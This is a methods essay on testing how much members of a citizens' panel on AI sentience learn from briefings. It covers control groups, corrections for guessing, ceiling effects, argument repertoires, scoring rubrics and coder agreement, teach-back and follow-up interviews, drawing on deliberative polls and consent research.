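The drop on the death penalty is harder to explain. The questionnaire also asked whether the death penalty was the right sentence for some crimes, and some participants may have come to confuse a proposal with the law. Chance could also have produced the drop. Members of a panel on AI sentience who spend hours on what would follow if a theory were true might similarly come to believe that the theory is established.

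Each of the eight statements tested recall of a single fact. The answers show that participants learned some striking facts about prisons, but not whether anyone could use them in an argument.

### Control groups and held-back questions

Before the weekend began, the people who came to Manchester already knew the answer more often than those who stayed at home on five of the eight statements, by 7 to 11 points. The researchers avoided crediting the event with this existing knowledge by testing participants both before and after it, rather than testing them only at the end and comparing them with the general public.

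The Manchester poll had no control group to show how much the rest of the country learned about prisons in the same weeks, so it could not rule out the news as a source of what participants learned. Luskin and colleagues think outside events are an implausible explanation for the participants' changes of opinion, because nothing obvious had appeared in the media. Organisers of a panel on AI sentience could hardly say the same, because heads of AI companies are arguing about the subject in public.

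The National Issues Convention, an American deliberative poll held in 1996, had two control groups. Interviewers telephoned a fresh random sample at about the time the event ended, and they re-interviewed a random half of the people who had given a first interview but had not attended. People who take the same quiz a second time may do better because they remember the questions or because the first round made them curious enough to look things up. If re-interviewed people outscore a fresh sample, which has not seen the quiz before, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference is a practice effect.

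Testers then subtract the control group's gain from the panel's. If a panel's score rises from 40 to 70 per cent, and the score of a control group interviewed twice without the briefing rises from 40 to 46 per cent, testers attribute 24 of the panel's 30 points to the briefing.

A control group does not protect against teaching to the test. Briefers who have seen the quiz will tend to cover its answers, even if they don't mean to. A neuroscientist who knows that the quiz asks what integrated information theory implies for a new chip may well use that chip as an example. Panelists can then score full marks by remembering the example, without being able to apply the theory to anything else.

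This is why testers never show the twin questions to the people who write the briefing, and give them to panelists only in the last round. If panelists improve greatly on the repeated questions but do no better than the control group on the twins, either the briefers taught to the quiz or the panelists remembered it. To tell which, testers can check whether the re-interviewed control group, which had the practice but not the briefing, also improved greatly on the repeated questions.

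Because panelists have no earlier score on the held-back questions, a control group must answer them too, and the comparison must allow for any head start like the Manchester participants'. A large panel can instead be split at random, with half the members taking version A before the briefing and version B afterwards, and the other half taking them in the opposite order. Everyone then answers new questions in the second round, and any difference in difficulty between the versions averages out. But some methods of correcting for guessing need the same person's answers to the same question in both rounds, so it makes sense to include a core of the same questions in both versions.

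### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a question has four options, and 40 per cent of panelists answer it correctly before the briefing and 70 per cent afterwards. Some of those correct answers are luck. If a share *k* of panelists know the answer and everyone else picks at random among *m* options, then the share who answer correctly, *p*, is

p = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for *k* gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

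With four options, 1/m is 0.25. Before the briefing, 40 per cent answered correctly, and (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, so 20 per cent knew the answer. Afterwards, 70 per cent answered correctly, and (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, so 60 per cent knew it. The share who knew the answer rose by 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for the share who answered correctly.

Guessing makes the observed gain smaller than the real one, because fewer people need to guess after the briefing. If 80 of 100 panelists do not know the answer to a four-option question beforehand, about 20 of them will guess it correctly. If only 40 do not know it afterward, about 10 will. The number of correct answers then rises by 30, although 40 people learned the answer. The observed gain is therefore three-quarters of the real gain with four options, and half with true-false questions.

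The correction for guessing assumes that people who do not know the answer choose evenly among the options, but often they don't. Suppose a four-option question on integrated information theory includes a tempting wrong answer, the common misreading that a machine becomes more conscious as it processes more data. Before the briefing, 20 panelists in 100 know the answer, 50 choose the tempting option and 30 divide evenly among the other three. Ten of those 30 guess correctly, so 30 per cent of the panel answers correctly, but the formula gives an estimate of only 7 per cent who knew. If the briefing clears up the misconception and 60 per cent know the answer afterwards, with the rest now guessing evenly among all four options, the corrected gain is 53 points. The real gain is 40, which in this case is also what simple subtraction gives. Testers can spot the problem in the pilot because the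 wrong answers will cluster on one option.

Partial knowledge can make the formula overestimate how many panelists know the answer. If nobody knows it but everybody can rule out two of the four options, about half the panel will guess correctly, and the formula will count a third of the panel as knowing the answer. A pair of options that almost nobody chooses is a sign of this problem.

The formula also fails if panelists may answer "don't know". In Manchester, only 20 per cent of participants correctly marked the statement on life prisoners as true before the weekend. The formula for two options would put the share who knew the answer at minus 59 per cent. It assumes that participants who didn't know the answer guessed at random, but many had either said they didn't know or believed that the statement was false.

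When people can decline to guess, testers estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. On four-option questions, every three wrong answers suggest one lucky guess; on true-false questions, each wrong answer suggests one. The true-false rule amounts to giving one point for a right answer, zero for no answer and minus one for a wrong answer. Luskin and colleagues tried this scoring in their analysis of who changed their minds in Manchester, and it made very small differences, in no consistent direction.

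Researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. If the quiz leaves it out, people who would have admitted ignorance have to guess. But some people who half know the answer will choose "don't know" when it is offered, so cautious people score lower than bold ones with the same knowledge. Luskin, Helfer and Sood (2016), in *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes*, think this second problem is smaller. They cite earlier research in which lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions were several times as common as wrong and "don't know" answers that hid real knowledge. That favours offering the option, with the same wording in both rounds, and reporting how many people chose it.

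The right answer to some questions about AI sentience is that nobody knows, so the quiz should distinguish that answer from a panelist's own uncertainty, for instance by offering both "Experts disagree about this" and "I am not sure". If fewer panelists choose "I am not sure" after the briefing and more choose wrong answers, the panel has become more confident but not more knowledgeable.

### Estimating guesses from two rounds of answers

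The standard correction calculates the rate of lucky guesses from the number of answer options. Cor and Sood (2016), in *Guessing and Forgetting*, developed a way to estimate that rate from panelists' own answers. They use a latent class model, which statistically sorts people into groups that can't be observed directly. For a question without a "don't know" option, the three groups are people who know the answer in both rounds, people who learn it between rounds, and people who never know it. The model's main assumption is that nobody loses knowledge in the short time between rounds.

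Here is how 200 panelists might answer the four-option question that 40 per cent got right before and 70 per cent after.

| | Wrong after | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong before** | 45 | 75 |
| **Right before** | 15 | 65 |

Fifteen panelists appear to have forgotten the answer. If we assume that nobody really forgets, they never knew it and guessed correctly the first time but not the second. On the same assumption, all 60 people in the "wrong after" column must have been guessing in both rounds. Fifteen of those 60 were right the first time, so the rate of lucky guesses is 25 per cent.

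A quarter of the people who still did not know the answer after the briefing guessed correctly, so the 60 who were wrong are three-quarters of the 80 who did not know. By the same reasoning, the 120 who were wrong before the briefing are three-quarters of the 160 who did not know at the start. So 80 people, or 40 per cent of the panel, learned the answer, and the remaining 40 knew it all along.

This agrees with the standard correction because the invented panelists guessed evenly. When people guess unevenly, the model has an advantage because it doesn't assume that a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. In the example of the tempting wrong option, the real gain is 40 points and the standard correction gives 53. The model would give about 46, provided that people who never learn the answer were as likely to guess it in the first round as those who learn it later. This is still too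 high because the model assumes the same rate of lucky guesses in both rounds, while in this example the briefing changed how people guess as well as what they know.

If a question offers "don't know", the table has nine cells and the model needs more groups, including people who first choose "don't know" and later learn the answer. Cor and Sood, in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, treat questions without the option separately and warn that guessing distorts the results of those questions even more.

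When Cor and Sood applied their model to data from deliberative polls, estimates of learning rose by about 13 per cent, so an observed gain of 10 points would become a little over 11. The standard correction for a four-option question adds far more, increasing the gain by one-third. Simulations also suggested that the simple difference between scores before and after underestimates learning on average, while the model's estimate does not.

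The results for men and women changed more. The adjustment eliminated the gender gap in learning and halved the gap in political knowledge before deliberation. This is plausibly because men and women differ in how readily they guess when unsure, so raw scores partly reflect willingness to guess. Organisers should therefore correct for guessing before concluding that one group on a panel needs more help with the material.

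The assumption that nobody loses knowledge may not hold on this subject. A panelist might arrive with a rough but correct idea of what global workspace theory claims, hear three more theories in an afternoon and leave with all of them mixed up. The model would count this as a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. Testers can look for questions on which more people go from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which should happen only by chance if nobody lost knowledge. The Manchester statement about the death penalty fits this pattern. If a similar result appeared while a panel was still meeting, it would be a reason to ask members what they had understood.

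Organisers do not need to program these corrections themselves. *Using guess*, a guide to software that makes them, covers multiple-choice questions that the same people answer in both rounds. According to the guide, guessing is not a serious issue when people write their own answers.

### When the people who learn most show no gain

Even with a perfect correction for guessing, a quiz can miss much of what people learn because it covers very little of what there is to know. Suppose three panelists each increase their knowledge of consciousness science by half. Ann knows 20 facts and learns 10 more, Ben knows 100 and learns 50, and Carla knows 400 and learns 200. On a ten-question quiz, Ann might go from one correct answer to two and Ben from four to six, while Carla gets all ten right both times. Carla's score shows no gain, although she learned more than Ann and Ben combined.

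Luskin, Helfer and Sood argue that knowledge quizzes routinely produce a ceiling effect, in which well-informed people soon reach the top of the scale. They define a person's true knowledge as the fraction they know of everything relevant that anyone could know. For any public issue, that fraction is tiny. Quizzes are short and easy because question writers cannot ask what they don't know themselves and avoid questions so hard that nearly everyone would fail. Well-informed people also tend to learn the most, because new information is easier to retain when it connects with something already known.

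In their mathematical version, a person who starts with true knowledge *X* ends with *βX*, where *β* is greater than 1. The true gain is (β − 1)X, which rises steadily with *X*. The expected quiz score follows a curve, bX + cX², in which *b* is positive and *c* negative, so that scores climb quickly at first and then flatten. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the expected observed gain:

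(β − 1)bX + (β² − 1)cX²

The second term is negative and grows faster than the first. Observed gain therefore rises with starting knowledge until that knowledge reaches half the highest level in the population, then falls. If enough panelists start above that halfway point, observed gain and true learning are negatively correlated, so panelists who learned more tend to show smaller gains.

They tested whether the choice between observed gain and final quiz score as the measure of learning matters in practice, using the Manchester data and a 1999 Australian deliberative poll about a constitutional referendum. With each measure, they estimated whether people who learned more also changed their opinions more. The analysis allowed for how far each person's first opinion lay from the average in their small group, since people tend to move towards the views of those around them. For Manchester,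 where opinions ran on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effects of learning were as follows:

| Support for | Direction in which the panel moved | Effect using observed gain | Effect using final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter punishment | Down | 0.01 | −0.07* |
| More police powers and resources | Down | −0.01 | −0.10* |
| Relaxing suspects' procedural rights | Down | −0.02 | −0.09* |
| Tackling social causes of crime | Up | 0.04 | −0.01 |
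| Self-protection by citizens | Down | 0.01 | −0.06* |

Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A figure of −0.10 means that someone with a perfect final score moved a tenth of the scale further against police powers than someone who got everything wrong, other things being equal. Across the two polls, final score had a significant effect in five of the six analyses and observed gain in one. A researcher who used only observed gain would have concluded that learning was almost unrelated to the changes of opinion in Manchester.

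Luskin, Helfer and Sood also ran many simulations, in which final score correlated more strongly with true learning, on average, than observed gain did. The size of this advantage is uncertain because their 2016 draft gives inconsistent figures. The average correlations are 0.63 for final score and 0.25 for observed gain in the text, but 0.46 and 0.37 in a table, which also shows final score ahead in 87 per cent of cases.

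They advise using the final score to compare individuals, and using observed gain only to describe the group as a whole, because no better measure is available. They think that adding more questions or harder ones improves observed gain only slightly as a measure. They see more promise in a computerised quiz that gives harder questions to people who answer the earlier ones correctly.

A high final score may only show that someone already knew the subject, which is a weakness in the advice. When Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell replaced the final score with the score from before the weekend, they got essentially the same results. Their regressions show that better-informed people changed their views more, but cannot separate what people learned in Manchester from what they knew when they arrived. The 2016 argument avoids this problem only by assuming that people who know more at the start learn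 more, and that those who start out knowing nothing learn nothing.

That assumption is doubtful for a panel on AI sentience. Most members will start out knowing very little about theories of consciousness, so few will score near the ceiling, and a beginner can surely learn that the theories disagree. Observed gain may work better here than it did for crime. If unbriefed people in the pilot score above 80 per cent on part of the quiz, testers should expect a ceiling there and add harder questions.

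Organisers who want to know whether the briefing worked need the group's gain in score, corrected for guessing and compared with a control group's. They need the final score to judge whether the people who voted understood the issue, since it doesn't matter for the verdict whether a member learned about recurrent processing that weekend or ten years earlier.

### Looking up the answers

The Manchester participants filled in their second questionnaire at the event, but many panels now meet online, and their members answer quizzes at home, where they can search for the answers. Searching in the first round inflates the starting score and hides real learning, while searching in the last round makes the panel appear to have learned more than it has.

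Testers can include a catch question about a detail that the briefing leaves out and almost nobody would know, such as the number of pages in Bernard Baars's first book on the global workspace. If several panelists answer it correctly, people are looking things up. Long pauses before answering obscure questions are a weaker sign, because panelists may just be thinking.

Search engines help mainly with recall, so testers could once rely on questions that asked people to apply a theory to an unfamiliar machine. Panelists can now paste such a question into a chatbot and get a reasoned answer in seconds. Testers should be suspicious if panelists do as well on the hardest application questions as on simple recall, answer a long scenario faster than anyone could read it, or explain their answers in nearly the same words as each other.

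None of these signs proves that a particular person cheated. A better check on the whole panel is to supervise a random part of it, in a room or on a video call, while the rest take the quiz at home. If the people at home score clearly higher, the gap gives a rough estimate of how much help they had.

The safest course is to supervise everyone who takes the quiz, including the control group. Testing panelists in the hall and sending the control group a link is cheaper, but then only the control group can look up the answers, so a briefing that worked may seem to have taught very little.

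## Asking panelists to explain: open answers, self-ratings and interviews

Recognising the right answer among four options is easier than producing it. In the sample question about moving a chatbot to new chips, a panelist may choose the option about physical structure only because those words appeared on a slide, and be unable to explain why the structure matters. Panelists have no list of options to choose from during discussions, so those who can only recognise a theory will struggle to use it there.

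A quiz also detects only the mistakes its writers foresaw. If several members leave the briefing believing that the experts voted on the five theories and global workspace theory won, the quiz will miss this mistake unless a wrong option mentions a vote. People who explain something in their own words reveal such mistakes without prompting.

### Asking panelists whether they understood

The simplest alternative to a quiz is to ask panelists whether they learned anything. Muhlberger (2007), in *Report to the Deliberative Democracy Consortium*, found that several organisers did this, usually in a single survey at the end of the event. He considers the answers unreliable because participants know what the organisers hope to hear. Anyone who did not actively dislike the event will probably report some benefit, whether or not there was one. He recommends quizzing participants instead.

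In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters study a ballot measure for several days, then write a statement about it for the rest of the electorate. Researchers asked the panelists afterwards whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision, and large majorities said yes. A "yes" shows that a panelist felt ready to vote, but not whether they could explain the measure. A "no" is more informative because the panelist gave it despite the pressure to please, and organisers should find out before the vote what was missing.

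Asking for a rating both before and after the event is an improvement. Norwegian researchers did this at two one-day deliberative polls in June and September 2022, on whether public authorities should use AI in decisions such as where to settle refugees. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) reports the self-ratings of 118 participants and a control group of 89, on five-point scales from "no knowledge at all" to "very good knowledge". The published averages evidently treat 1 as the best rating, so the figures below are reversed to make a higher number mean more knowledge.

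| How well respondents said they knew | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI | 2.39 | 2.78 | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| How Norway decides where refugees settle | 2.07 | 2.56 | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| How the welfare agency chooses people on sick leave for a meeting about returning to work | 2.11 | 2.48 | 2.03 | 1.92 |

Subtracting the small change among the controls leaves a rise of 0.38 points for AI, about half a standard deviation of the participants' first ratings. After the event, no participant reported "very good knowledge" of AI or "no knowledge at all". The comparison with the controls makes it unlikely that news about AI caused the rise. But only the participants had spent a day as the researchers' guests, so they may have given higher ratings out of politeness, because they had learned something, or both. The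 ratings alone cannot separate these explanations.

Self-ratings can fall while knowledge rises. A panelist may arrive thinking that consciousness just means being awake, and rate their understanding at 4. After a day learning about five conflicting theories, they may rate it at 2 because they have discovered how much there is to know.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the opposite error, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters, then to write a step-by-step explanation of how some of them worked, and then to rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. People had mistaken their familiarity with a device for an ability to explain it, and noticed only when they tried. Ratings fell more for devices than for facts, such as capital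 cities, or procedures, such as baking biscuits.

Understanding a theory of consciousness, like understanding a helicopter, means knowing how the parts produce the result, not just recalling a fact such as the name of a capital city. Panelists are therefore likely to overrate their understanding of the theories in the briefing, although nobody seems to have tested that. More generally, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses in 2014 and found an average correlation of only 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and their measured performance.

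Organisers can still use self-ratings alongside a test. Panelists who rate themselves highly but explain the theories badly are the most likely to mislead others at their table, and those who rate themselves low but explain the theories well may be keeping useful points to themselves.

### Counting the reasons people can give

Open questions are the next most expensive method. *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality* (Cappella, Price and Nir, 2002) introduced the best-known way of scoring them. A person's argument repertoire consists of the relevant reasons they can give for their own opinion and the relevant reasons they can give for why others might hold the opposite one. Someone who can give four reasons for a ban and none against it has a lopsided repertoire, however well they argue.

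The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire* describes the original procedure. Respondents said whether they felt favourable or unfavourable towards each of the two main American parties, then answered four open questions about why they felt that way and why other people might feel the opposite. Each relevant reason earned one point. A reason was relevant if public debate recognised it as plausible, so "I know some Republicans" earned nothing.

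The method does not measure whether reasons are accurate. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn, whose work inspired it, also looked for genuine evidence behind people's reasons, but she needed face-to-face interviews with a series of follow-up questions to get even a little. Cappella and his colleagues wanted a method that would fit into a survey, so they dropped the requirement for evidence and left accuracy to be measured with ordinary knowledge questions.

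Researchers might ask a panel on AI sentience what reasons people would give for and against requiring a licence to build a system that experts have declared a sentience candidate. A panelist might write that supporters want licences because scientists have shown that chatbots suffer. That claim is false, but the answer would earn a point because some supporters may well argue this. Coders should therefore record separately whether each reason agrees with the briefing.

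Testers also need a list of acceptable reasons before they start, or they will credit whatever they have heard before. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a study of an automated discussion moderator, compiled its list of arguments about AI in healthcare from replies to open-ended questions sent to 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society across Europe. Testers could do the same with consciousness scientists, AI developers and animal welfare groups. They should leave room to add panelists' own reasons, because the experts will miss some.

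*How Can You Think That?* (2013), a draft paper, reports on a deliberative poll in the Omagh district of Northern Ireland that used similar questions to find out whether people learn the other side's reasons. The poll was about the future of local schools, many of which had mainly Catholic or mainly Protestant pupils. Researchers interviewed 568 parents of school-age children and invited them to a day of discussion, and 124 took part.

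At the end of the day, participants considered four proposals. For each, they listed up to five reasons that strong supporters would give and up to five that strong opponents would give, whatever their own opinion. A month later 93 of them answered again, along with a control group of 150 people. The averages for those 93 participants and the controls were as follows:

| Proposal | Reasons | Participants, end of the day | Participants, a month later | Control group |
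|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-ability schools with the same curriculum | For | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| | Against | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Balanced Catholic and Protestant enrolment | For | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.27 |
| | Against | 2.03 | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| Some shared classes between partner schools | For | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| | Against | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Combining primary and post-primary pupils | For | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
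| | Against | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| **All eight questions** | | **11.03** | **9.43** | **8.04** |

At the end of the day, participants gave about three more reasons than the controls, or 37 per cent more. A month later the difference had shrunk to 1.4 reasons, which was significant only by a lenient one-tailed test. Both groups' totals were small, given that the form had space for 40 reasons. The typical control gave one reason per side, and participants gave about 1.4 per side after a whole day on the subject.

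The researchers never asked for reasons before the event, so they had to assume that participants and controls started out alike. This is reasonable, since the two groups did not differ significantly in factual knowledge or education. The assumption would be riskier in other settings, because Cappella and colleagues found that people with larger repertoires were more likely to attend online discussions. People who volunteer for a panel on machine consciousness may likewise arrive with more arguments than those who do not. The draft recommends asking for reasons both before and after the event. Another flaw probably made the participants' lead look smaller than it was, because 11 per cent of the controls had heard about the event, and these people had also read and talked more about education.

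Effort is harder to separate from knowledge. The drop after a month may mean that participants forgot some reasons, or that they were less willing to write them down. People also tended to give fewer reasons on later questions than on earlier ones, perhaps because they were tiring. Effort may also explain part of the participants' original lead, since people who have just spent a day discussing schools are probably more willing than people at home to fill in a long form on the subject. Testers can ask fewer questions, vary their order and pay both groups the same amount for their time.

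The totals also don't show that, on shared classes, participants gave more reasons in favour than the controls did but hardly any more against. Most had arrived supporting the proposals, so the opposing arguments may have come up less often in the small groups. Similarly, a panel whose members mostly arrive certain that no machine can feel might learn several new reasons for doubting AI sentience and none for taking it seriously. A single combined score would make this look like balanced learning.

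Religious hostility seems to have done little to hinder learning. Protestants learned at least as many reasons for balanced enrolment as Catholics did, even though some had cause to think their community would lose by it. Participants in small groups with more varied opinions gave more reasons afterwards. Price, Cappella and Nir (2002), in *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?*, found something similar in a survey of 1,684 Americans, where those who encountered more disagreement could give more reasons for it. The survey can't establish the cause, because people who already know many reasons may seek out disagreement, but the Omagh researchers assigned participants to groups at random. This is a good reason to mix sceptics and believers at every table.

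It is less clear whether people learn arguments from the discussion or from the reading. In Omagh, the amount of briefing material participants had read did not predict how many reasons they gave, but Muhlberger cites research in which discussion taught people little beyond what they had already learned from informative texts. Meeting opponents may matter more for learning their reasons than for learning facts. *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos* (Maier and Bächtiger, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 300 Germans on political rights for foreigners, in which a short online deliberation led to larger argument repertoires. Participants who already held negative views became more sceptical, so people can learn the other side's reasons without accepting them.

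### Explaining a theory, and scoring the explanation

A list of reasons shows that a panelist knows what people argue about, but not necessarily that they understand a theory. Testers can check their understanding by asking for an account of the theory that its adherents would accept. For example, they might ask, "In your own words, what makes information conscious according to global workspace theory, and what would that mean for a machine?" Panelists can write a useful answer in three or four minutes.

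Coders then need a rubric, which is a written description of what earns each score. A simple one runs from 0 to 3.

| Score | The answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | is blank, describes a different theory or repeats a misconception |
| 1 | uses correct words from the briefing without explaining what happens in the workspace |
| 2 | explains the central claim in a way that an adherent would accept |
| 3 | does the same and correctly works out what follows for a machine |

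Here are two invented answers.

- *Answer A:* "The brain has a global workspace and consciousness is when information is globally broadcast in the workspace. A machine would need to be global as well."
- *Answer B:* "Most of what your brain does, you don't notice. There's only room for a few things at a time in the bit that everything else can listen to, and those are the things you're aware of. If you built a computer that way it could be conscious too, but just giving it more data wouldn't do it."

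Answer A scores 1. Every important word in it comes from the briefing, but the writer never says what receives the broadcast or why it matters, and seems to attach no meaning to "global". Answer B scores 3. The writer has understood the limited capacity and the sharing of information, and draws the right conclusion about a machine, all without using the words "workspace" or "broadcast". A program that counted key terms would rank A above B, and a tired human coder might do the same.

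Before using the rubric, testers should send it with a dozen answers from the pilot to one adherent and one critic of the theory. If the adherent rejects an answer that scores 2, the rubric needs changing. Coders should not know who wrote an answer, how that person voted or whether they wrote it before or after the briefing. In the Omagh study, a student drafted categories for the reasons and tried them on a sample. Two undergraduates who did not know the researchers' hypotheses then coded the answers separately, and a third person settled their disagreements.

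Two coders will never agree on everything, so testers have to report how far they did. Suppose they score the same 100 answers:

| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 0** | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **A gives 1** | 4 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| **A gives 2** | 0 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| **A gives 3** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

They agree on 74 answers, differ by one point on 25 and by two points on one. Simple agreement is therefore 74 per cent, but some of that would have happened by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that the Omagh team chose, allows for this:

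α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the coders' actual disagreement, and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale like this one, testers can measure disagreement by the squared difference between two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Here D<sub>o</sub> is (25 × 1 + 1 × 4)/100, or 0.29. D<sub>e</sub>, the average squared difference if all 200 scores were paired at random, is about 1.77. Alpha is then 1 − 0.29/1.77, or 0.84. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is good enough to rely on, and results below about 0.67 are not.

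Simple agreement can be misleading when most answers are of similar quality. Suppose both coders give 90 of the 100 answers a 1. They disagree on the other ten, with each coder giving a 2 to five answers that the other scored 1. They agree on 90 per cent of the answers, but alpha is slightly below zero because they never agree on which answers deserve a 2. Reporting only the 90 per cent would hide that the coders could not tell a good answer from a poor one.

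If 150 panelists answer three questions before and after the briefing, two coders who each spend a minute on every answer will need 30 hours between them to code all 900. Organisers will be tempted to use a language model instead. In 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 models. The models' codes led to wrong statistical conclusions for about a third of hypotheses with the best models and about half with small ones. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but testers still won't know how a particular model will handle a particular rubric.

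Testers can check a model's scoring by having two people score a random sample of perhaps 150 answers, from both before and after the briefing, and calculating alpha between the model and the people. They should also look at the direction of the model's errors. A model that gives fluent answers an extra point will favour educated panelists, and one that gives an extra point for key terms will exaggerate the effect of the briefing, because panelists learn the terms there.

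The training that shapes what chatbots say about their own consciousness might also affect how a model scores a panelist's claim that chatbots can or cannot feel. Testers can check for this by writing pairs of answers that explain a theory equally well but give opposite personal opinions about AI, then seeing whether the model gives both the same score.

### Teach-back

In teach-back, a person explains to the briefer what they have just heard, and the briefer immediately corrects any mistakes. The method comes from medicine, where patients and research volunteers must understand a treatment or study before they can properly consent to it. Medical researchers have probably tested lay comprehension more thoroughly than anyone else, with discouraging results. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) found in a systematic review, *The reality of informed consent*, that patients had a limited understanding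 of the basic components of what they had agreed to. Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues (2013) observe in *Interactive Informed Consent* that many people sign without understanding a study's purpose, its risks or their own rights, and that researchers rarely obtain proof of comprehension.

Research staff often think they have checked participants' understanding when they have not. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88 per cent of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no such confirmation in nearly 83 per cent of them. The two figures come from different staff, so they don't directly test whether anyone reported honestly. Most survey respondents said they checked by asking whether there were any questions, and only 35 per cent used teach-back. Asking for questions is a poor check because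 people who have missed a key point may not know what to ask, and in another study 40 per cent of research participants had not felt able to ask questions.

A facilitator on a panel who finishes a session with "Is everyone happy with that?" is making the same mistake. Teach-back would replace the question with a short procedure:

1. The briefer explains one idea, such as recurrent processing theory, in a few minutes.
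2. A facilitator asks a panelist to explain it as they would to a friend who missed the session. The facilitator says that this is a test of the briefing, and that any gaps are the briefer's problem.
3. The facilitator marks the explanation against three or four points written down in advance.
4. If a point is missing or wrong, the facilitator explains it again in different words.
5. The panelist tries again, and the facilitator records the second result separately from the first.

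The separate records are important because teach-back improves understanding as well as measuring it. The first attempt shows what the panelist understood after the briefing, while the second, made after individual help, may show only that they can repeat a sentence they heard a minute earlier. Organisers who want to know what panelists understood when they voted should test them again later, without help.

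The evidence for teach-back is promising but comes from studies that used simpler material. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2017 study by Slater and colleagues, which found that emergency patients who received teach-back remembered more of their discharge instructions, regardless of age or education. It also cites a meta-analysis of ways to improve surgical consent, in which interactive methods seemed to work best, especially those with feedback or teach-back. Leaflets, videos and digital materials had mixed results. A panel can't count on the same benefit, because explaining why two scientists disagree about recurrence in a language model is much harder than remembering when to take a tablet.

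Consent research is also a useful source of designs. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions tested in randomised trials, from multimedia presentations to longer discussions and quizzes with feedback. Panel organisers rarely compare two versions of a briefing, but they could easily do so during the pilot. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 334 healthy Americans a long, medium or short consent form and asked them to imagine that they were patients thinking of joining a study. They recruited extra people with less education, whose results an average can hide. An organiser could randomly assign three versions of a booklet on consciousness science in the same way.

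Consent researchers often test separate components of understanding. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a 2015 meta-analysis, looked for studies that tested, for example, whether people could name at least one risk and whether they realised that the treatment might not work. Failing to realise this is known as the therapeutic misconception. A panelist who assumes that a precaution must protect AI systems because experts put it on the shortlist makes a similar error. A single average score for the panel could hide the fact that nearly everyone made this error.

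Delaying a test can affect who takes it. Rowbotham and colleagues compared a paper consent form with an interactive tablet version that quizzed people and gave immediate feedback. Of the 90 participants asked to take an online test the next day, 69 did. A panel that tests its members at home could lose a similar share, perhaps mostly those who found the material hard.

Teach-back is practical for a panel of moderate size. If each of the 34 members of an average citizens' jury explains all five theories, at four minutes per explanation, the explanations alone take more than 11 hours of facilitators' time. If each explains two theories chosen at random, five facilitators can finish in under an hour, and the organisers still get about 13 or 14 explanations of each theory. Facilitators want their own table to do well, so someone from outside should score a sample of the recordings.

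### Interviews after the vote

Interviewers can ask panelists to clarify their answers, which a written form doesn't allow. This makes interviews the best way to tell understanding from repetition, but also the most labor-intensive. Twenty-four interviews of 40 minutes produce 16 hours of recordings to transcribe and code. Muhlberger warns that open-ended questions can take a lot of analysis and yield little firm information, though he thinks they may reveal how people reason. Asking every panelist the same set of questions reduces this problem.

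The six questions below are an illustration, and nobody has tried them on a panel.

1. Which theory of consciousness did you find least convincing, and how would one of its supporters defend it?
2. Two experts know exactly how a chatbot works. One thinks it might be conscious and the other is sure that it isn't. How is that possible?
3. A company builds a robot that has to find its own power and repair its own parts. Which of the experts you heard would find that important, and which would not?
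4. A friend tells you that a chatbot said it was lonely. What would you say to your friend?
5. What did the experts say that nobody knows yet?
6. Did anything you learned about the theories affect your vote? If not, what did you base it on?

The first question is about the theory panelists find least convincing, because people find it easy to explain a view they like. A good answer to the third might mention people who tie consciousness to living bodies, and add that even they could disagree about whether a self-maintaining robot is close enough to a living thing. The last question makes it easy for panelists to say that the science had no effect on their vote, since some will have voted on moral grounds that hardly depend on it and should not feel obliged to invent a connection.

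Whenever a panelist uses a phrase from the briefing, the interviewer follows it up with one or two probes:

- "Can you say that without using the word 'integrated'?"
- "Can you give me an example that wasn't in the briefing?"
- "What would have to change for the theory to give the opposite answer?"

A panelist who says that integrated information theory is "all about how integrated the system is" could earn a 1 or a 3, depending on what they mean. If they answer the first probe by saying that a computer connected to more databases would be more conscious, they have the common misconception. If they say that what counts is how strongly the physical parts affect one another, whatever program is running, they understand the theory. The coders should score the answer both before and after the probes, since the difference shows how much a written test would have missed or wrongly credited. Probes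 must not contain the answer, as "So it's about the hardware, then?" does, because the panelist may simply agree.

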